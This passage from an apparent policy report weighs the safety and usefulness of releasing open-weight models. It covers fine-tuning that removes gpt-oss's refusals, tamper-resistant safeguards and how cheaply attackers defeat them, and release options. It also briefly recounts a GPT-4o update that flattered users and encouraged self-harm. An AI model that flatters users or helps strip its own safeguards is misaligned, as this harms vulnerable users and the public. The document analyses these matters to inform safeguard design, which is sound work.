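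Fine-tuning raised gpt-oss's biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused, but hardly changed its cybersecurity scores. The fine-tuned model still did no better overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk threshold, and it was at most slightly ahead of the best open models. The researchers did not fine-tune those open models in the same way, so comparing them with gpt-oss probably overstates what gpt-oss added. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the test method but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

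Most of the biology tests used harmless tasks, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, as stand-ins for dangerous work. An honest laboratory would welcome a model that got better at finding these mistakes with training, but OpenAI had to count the improvement as a risk. Wallace and colleagues also say that a model that is easier to fine-tune could be riskier than another with the same scores. The same result can therefore be evidence of both usefulness and danger when the task is close to a restricted subject.

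The study also suggests that one of OpenAI's precautions had little effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when pretraining gpt-oss, but not when pretraining o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After the researchers removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well in biology. The halving probably did little to hinder biologists or protect the public. This is weak evidence, because the two models differ in other ways, and halving a dataset is much milder than removing a subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

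### Inkling and the staged path

Thinking Machines explained its decision to release Inkling in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company tested the model itself, gave four outside organisations early access, and ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case abilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether customisation, Inkling's main selling point, could make harmful abilities easier to use.

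For stronger models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. It might first offer a model to a few users through a monitored service, then to the public, and it could let some users fine-tune the model on the company's machines before anyone could download it. Each step would depend on evidence about the model and on how well society could defend itself, and the company might never make the model downloadable. It has not yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

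Inkling was released without a separate fine-tuning stage. When Inkling launched, Axios reported that its weights were already on Hugging Face and that customers could fine-tune it on Tinker. This is consistent with the company's view that Inkling was not at the frontier, but it means the staged path is still mostly a plan.

The company is also interested in whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, through data filtering or later training, but it doubts that this will be easy. A model that reasons well may work out what a filter removed, and dangerous knowledge may be too hard to distinguish from ordinary technical knowledge. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) had already listed selective restriction of fine-tuning as an open question, and Wallace and colleagues also expect developers to need ways to stop users from tuning a model towards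 certain tasks.

### The limits of comparing with existing models

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level without any one developer deciding to accept the total, so they recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

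The comparison also goes out of date quickly. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues rated every model they evaluated well below the "High" threshold in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute reported that in April 2026 two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. It also found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, on its narrower cybersecurity tasks. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites the institute's estimate that leading open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. A developer about to release the strongest open model can't rely on the reassuring results for gpt-oss.

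### What developers publish about adaptation

Neither company seems to have published a test of harmless fine-tuning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls the ability to modify open models "one of the most useful properties" they have. Its table of contents lists adversarial fine-tuning in biology and cybersecurity, but no harmless equivalent.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) advises against using the model for medical, legal or safety-critical decisions without additional fine-tuning, testing in that field and human oversight. Yet it gives dozens of benchmark scores for the released model and none for how well it learns medicine or law. It also says that filtering may have removed data "to advance safety or other objectives", but it doesn't name any subjects, so a toxicologist can't tell whether the model lacks knowledge they need. Two weeks after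 releasing Inkling, the company released a smaller model, again partly to support fine-tuning, according to its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

Other developers published less about safeguards. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language model families released in 2025. Six mentioned curating data for safety, none mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only gpt-oss came with a test of malicious fine-tuning. The researchers did not look for tests of harmless fine-tuning, which suggests that even specialists pay the subject little attention.

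A developer may have a safeguard that its model card doesn't mention, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) also found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the open models of seven developers, including Meta, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The losses from methods such as TAR and SpecDef are therefore mostly a problem that users might face in future. For now, people who adapt popular open models have to deal with ordinary safety training and, in some cases, filtered data.

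### Five ways to release a model

The options differ mainly in who bears the cost. The table assumes a model with some dangerous ability in biology.

| Option | Far-domain user (contract review) | Near-domain user (vaccine research) | Determined attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, no tamper resistance | Adapts the model freely | Adapts it freely, but may have to train away some refusals | Removes refusals quickly and cheaply |
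| Open weights, filtered data | Probably notices nothing | May have to teach the model the missing subject first | Has to do the same, and to find dangerous material |
| Resistant public version, adaptable version for vetted users | Loses little if the defence is selective | Applies for access and waits, or struggles with the public version | Breaks the defence, or steals the adaptable version |
| Hosted fine-tuning only | Loses a few points at most, but has to send data to the provider | Also risks wrongful rejection | Has to get past the provider's checks, and can lose access |
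| Staged release | Waits for the weights | Waits, or joins an early group of vetted users | Waits too, then faces whatever safeguards the final version has |

Releasing a model without tamper resistance is the best option for users but the worst for the public. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. This option also leaves some of the safety work to the people who adapt the model. OpenAI expects some businesses to add their own protections around gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines recommends filtering Inkling's inputs and outputs. The French developer Mistral sees this as an advantage. It told Axios that businesses can build in the controls their setting requires, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety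 pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)).

Filtering training data burdens users more evenly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks it as one of the two most important techniques, along with audits by outsiders with full access to the model. Its main weakness is that a vaccine group or an attacker with suitable data can cheaply restore the missing knowledge.

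In principle, virologists would be best off if developers gave the public a version that resists fine-tuning and gave vetted users an adaptable one. But a laboratory that keeps its data on site would need its own copy of the adaptable weights, and a single leak would make them public for good. Casper and colleagues discuss two partial solutions. Hardware locking ties a model to specific secure machines, but few small organisations have them. In split deployment, the user runs part of the model and the developer keeps the rest on a server. This slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small.

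Hosted fine-tuning keeps the weights private and lets the provider cut off an attacker's access. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service and so has an interest in the conclusion, argues that it offers most of the benefits of openness. That claim is probably right for contract review, but it is less true for a hospital that has to keep its records in house.

A staged release delays everyone, but it can give defenders a head start. Fine-tuning can help defenders too. Thinking Machines points out that the winning team in a US government contest fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Casper and colleagues add that developers who offer hosted fine-tuning as a trial before an open release would usually not restrict the training data, because they want to see how people would misuse the open model. Near-domain users might therefore have fewer fine-tuning jobs rejected during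 the trial than on a permanent service.

### When is a costly safeguard worthwhile?

The disagreement over costly safeguards is easier to follow as a comparison of two expected losses. A safeguard is worth having if:

$$r \, p \, H > \ell \, V$$

Here $p$ is the probability that someone uses the unprotected model to cause a catastrophe, $H$ is the harm, and $r$ is the share of that risk the safeguard removes. $V$ is the value users would get from adapting the model, and $\ell$ is the share of that value they lose.

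Suppose fine-tuning a model is worth $2 billion to its users, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is then $1 billion. A safeguard that costs users 5% of the value of fine-tuning has to remove more than 10% of the risk to be worthwhile. A safeguard that blocks all fine-tuning, as SpecDef nearly does, would not be worthwhile even if it removed all the risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100, blocking all fine-tuning would be justified if it removed more than 20% of the risk. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe with much confidence.

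Supporters of safeguards that reduce fine-tunability emphasise $H$ and the fact that a release is permanent. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month. On this view, a safeguard that stops only people with little skill could still remove much of the risk, if the danger comes largely from them.

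Critics emphasise $r$. Wallace and colleagues' attack on refusals required only mild changes to the training settings. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack lasting thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Unskilled attackers can wait for someone to publish the result, and anyone can switch to another model. Hedlin writes that most of the capable open models are Chinese, and the Future of Life Institute found no tamper resistance in models from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. If only American developers adopted a safeguard, it might mainly move users to those models. Hedlin concludes that the United States should make developing safer open models a national priority.

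Supporters of a defence would need to show that it holds up when outsiders attack it with well-chosen settings, that attackers could not use another model instead, and that the loss to near-domain users is tolerable. Critics would need to show that legitimate users lose much or move elsewhere, and that the alternatives are equally dangerous after the same malicious training. A study that fine-tuned several rival open models as thoroughly as OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss would help settle that last question.

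Critics currently have the stronger case on protection, because outside attackers have overcome even the best added defences fairly quickly. Their claim that safeguards burden every user is weaker, since most of the defences tested so far left models' ability to learn in fields far from the restricted ones nearly intact. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* mentions both complaints, that these methods weaken useful abilities and that attackers can get around them, but says it is far too early to dismiss the methods.

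If a model could help cause a catastrophe and its release is permanent, the supporters' argument is a much stronger reason to keep the weights private and offer hosted fine-tuning than to publish them behind a defence that may not last. Tamper resistance makes most sense for models of moderate risk, where delaying misuse or hindering amateurs is worthwhile. For those models, the drawbacks for ordinary users should weigh heavily in the decision.

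### Rules for modified models

The law places few duties on most people who fine-tune a model. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider with its own legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Those duties cover only the modification. A hospital's LoRA run is far below that limit, and restoring knowledge of a subject filtered from the training data probably would be too. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, may still apply to what the hospital builds.

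The European Union places more responsibility on the original developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to give outside evaluators adequate access to assess serious risks, which can include access to the version of a model with the fewest safety measures. That version is also close to the control a test of fine-tunability needs, a model without safeguards, so evaluators with permission to train both versions could measure how much the safeguards reduce fine-tunability.

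*Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and finds large differences in safety practice and no commonly adopted standards. Enforcement is difficult after release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and argues that export controls can work only at certain points. Governments can more easily require information before release than supervise what thousands of users do with their copies.

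### What a model card should report

The developer is usually the only one with an unprotected copy of the model, so outsiders can't measure the loss for themselves. The developer doesn't have to publish that copy, only the results of fine-tuning it. A useful model card would include:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | The methods used, the subjects they cover, and how much data the developer filtered out |
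| Harmless fine-tuning | Scores before and after, for the released model and the control, on at least one near and one far task |
| Conditions | Number of examples and steps, training method, number of runs and their spread, and results with both default and well-chosen settings |
| Side effects | Refusals of legitimate questions after fine-tuning, and any loss of unrelated abilities |
| Durability | Whether the safeguard survives harmless training, and how it fares against malicious training, in general terms |
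| Advice for users | Settings that work, and data or settings that could ruin the model |
| Other access | Who can apply for a more adaptable version, and how often any hosted service rejects harmless jobs in each field |

To take an invented example, a developer might report that fine-tuning with LoRA on 5,000 examples raised the control's score on an immunology exam from 52% to 71%, and the released model's from 50% to 66%, averaged over three runs. The released model would then have retained 84% of the control's gain. Adding a second task in a distant field would bring the total to 12 training runs, plus a search for good settings. A company that can afford to fine-tune its model to test the worst case can probably afford these runs too.
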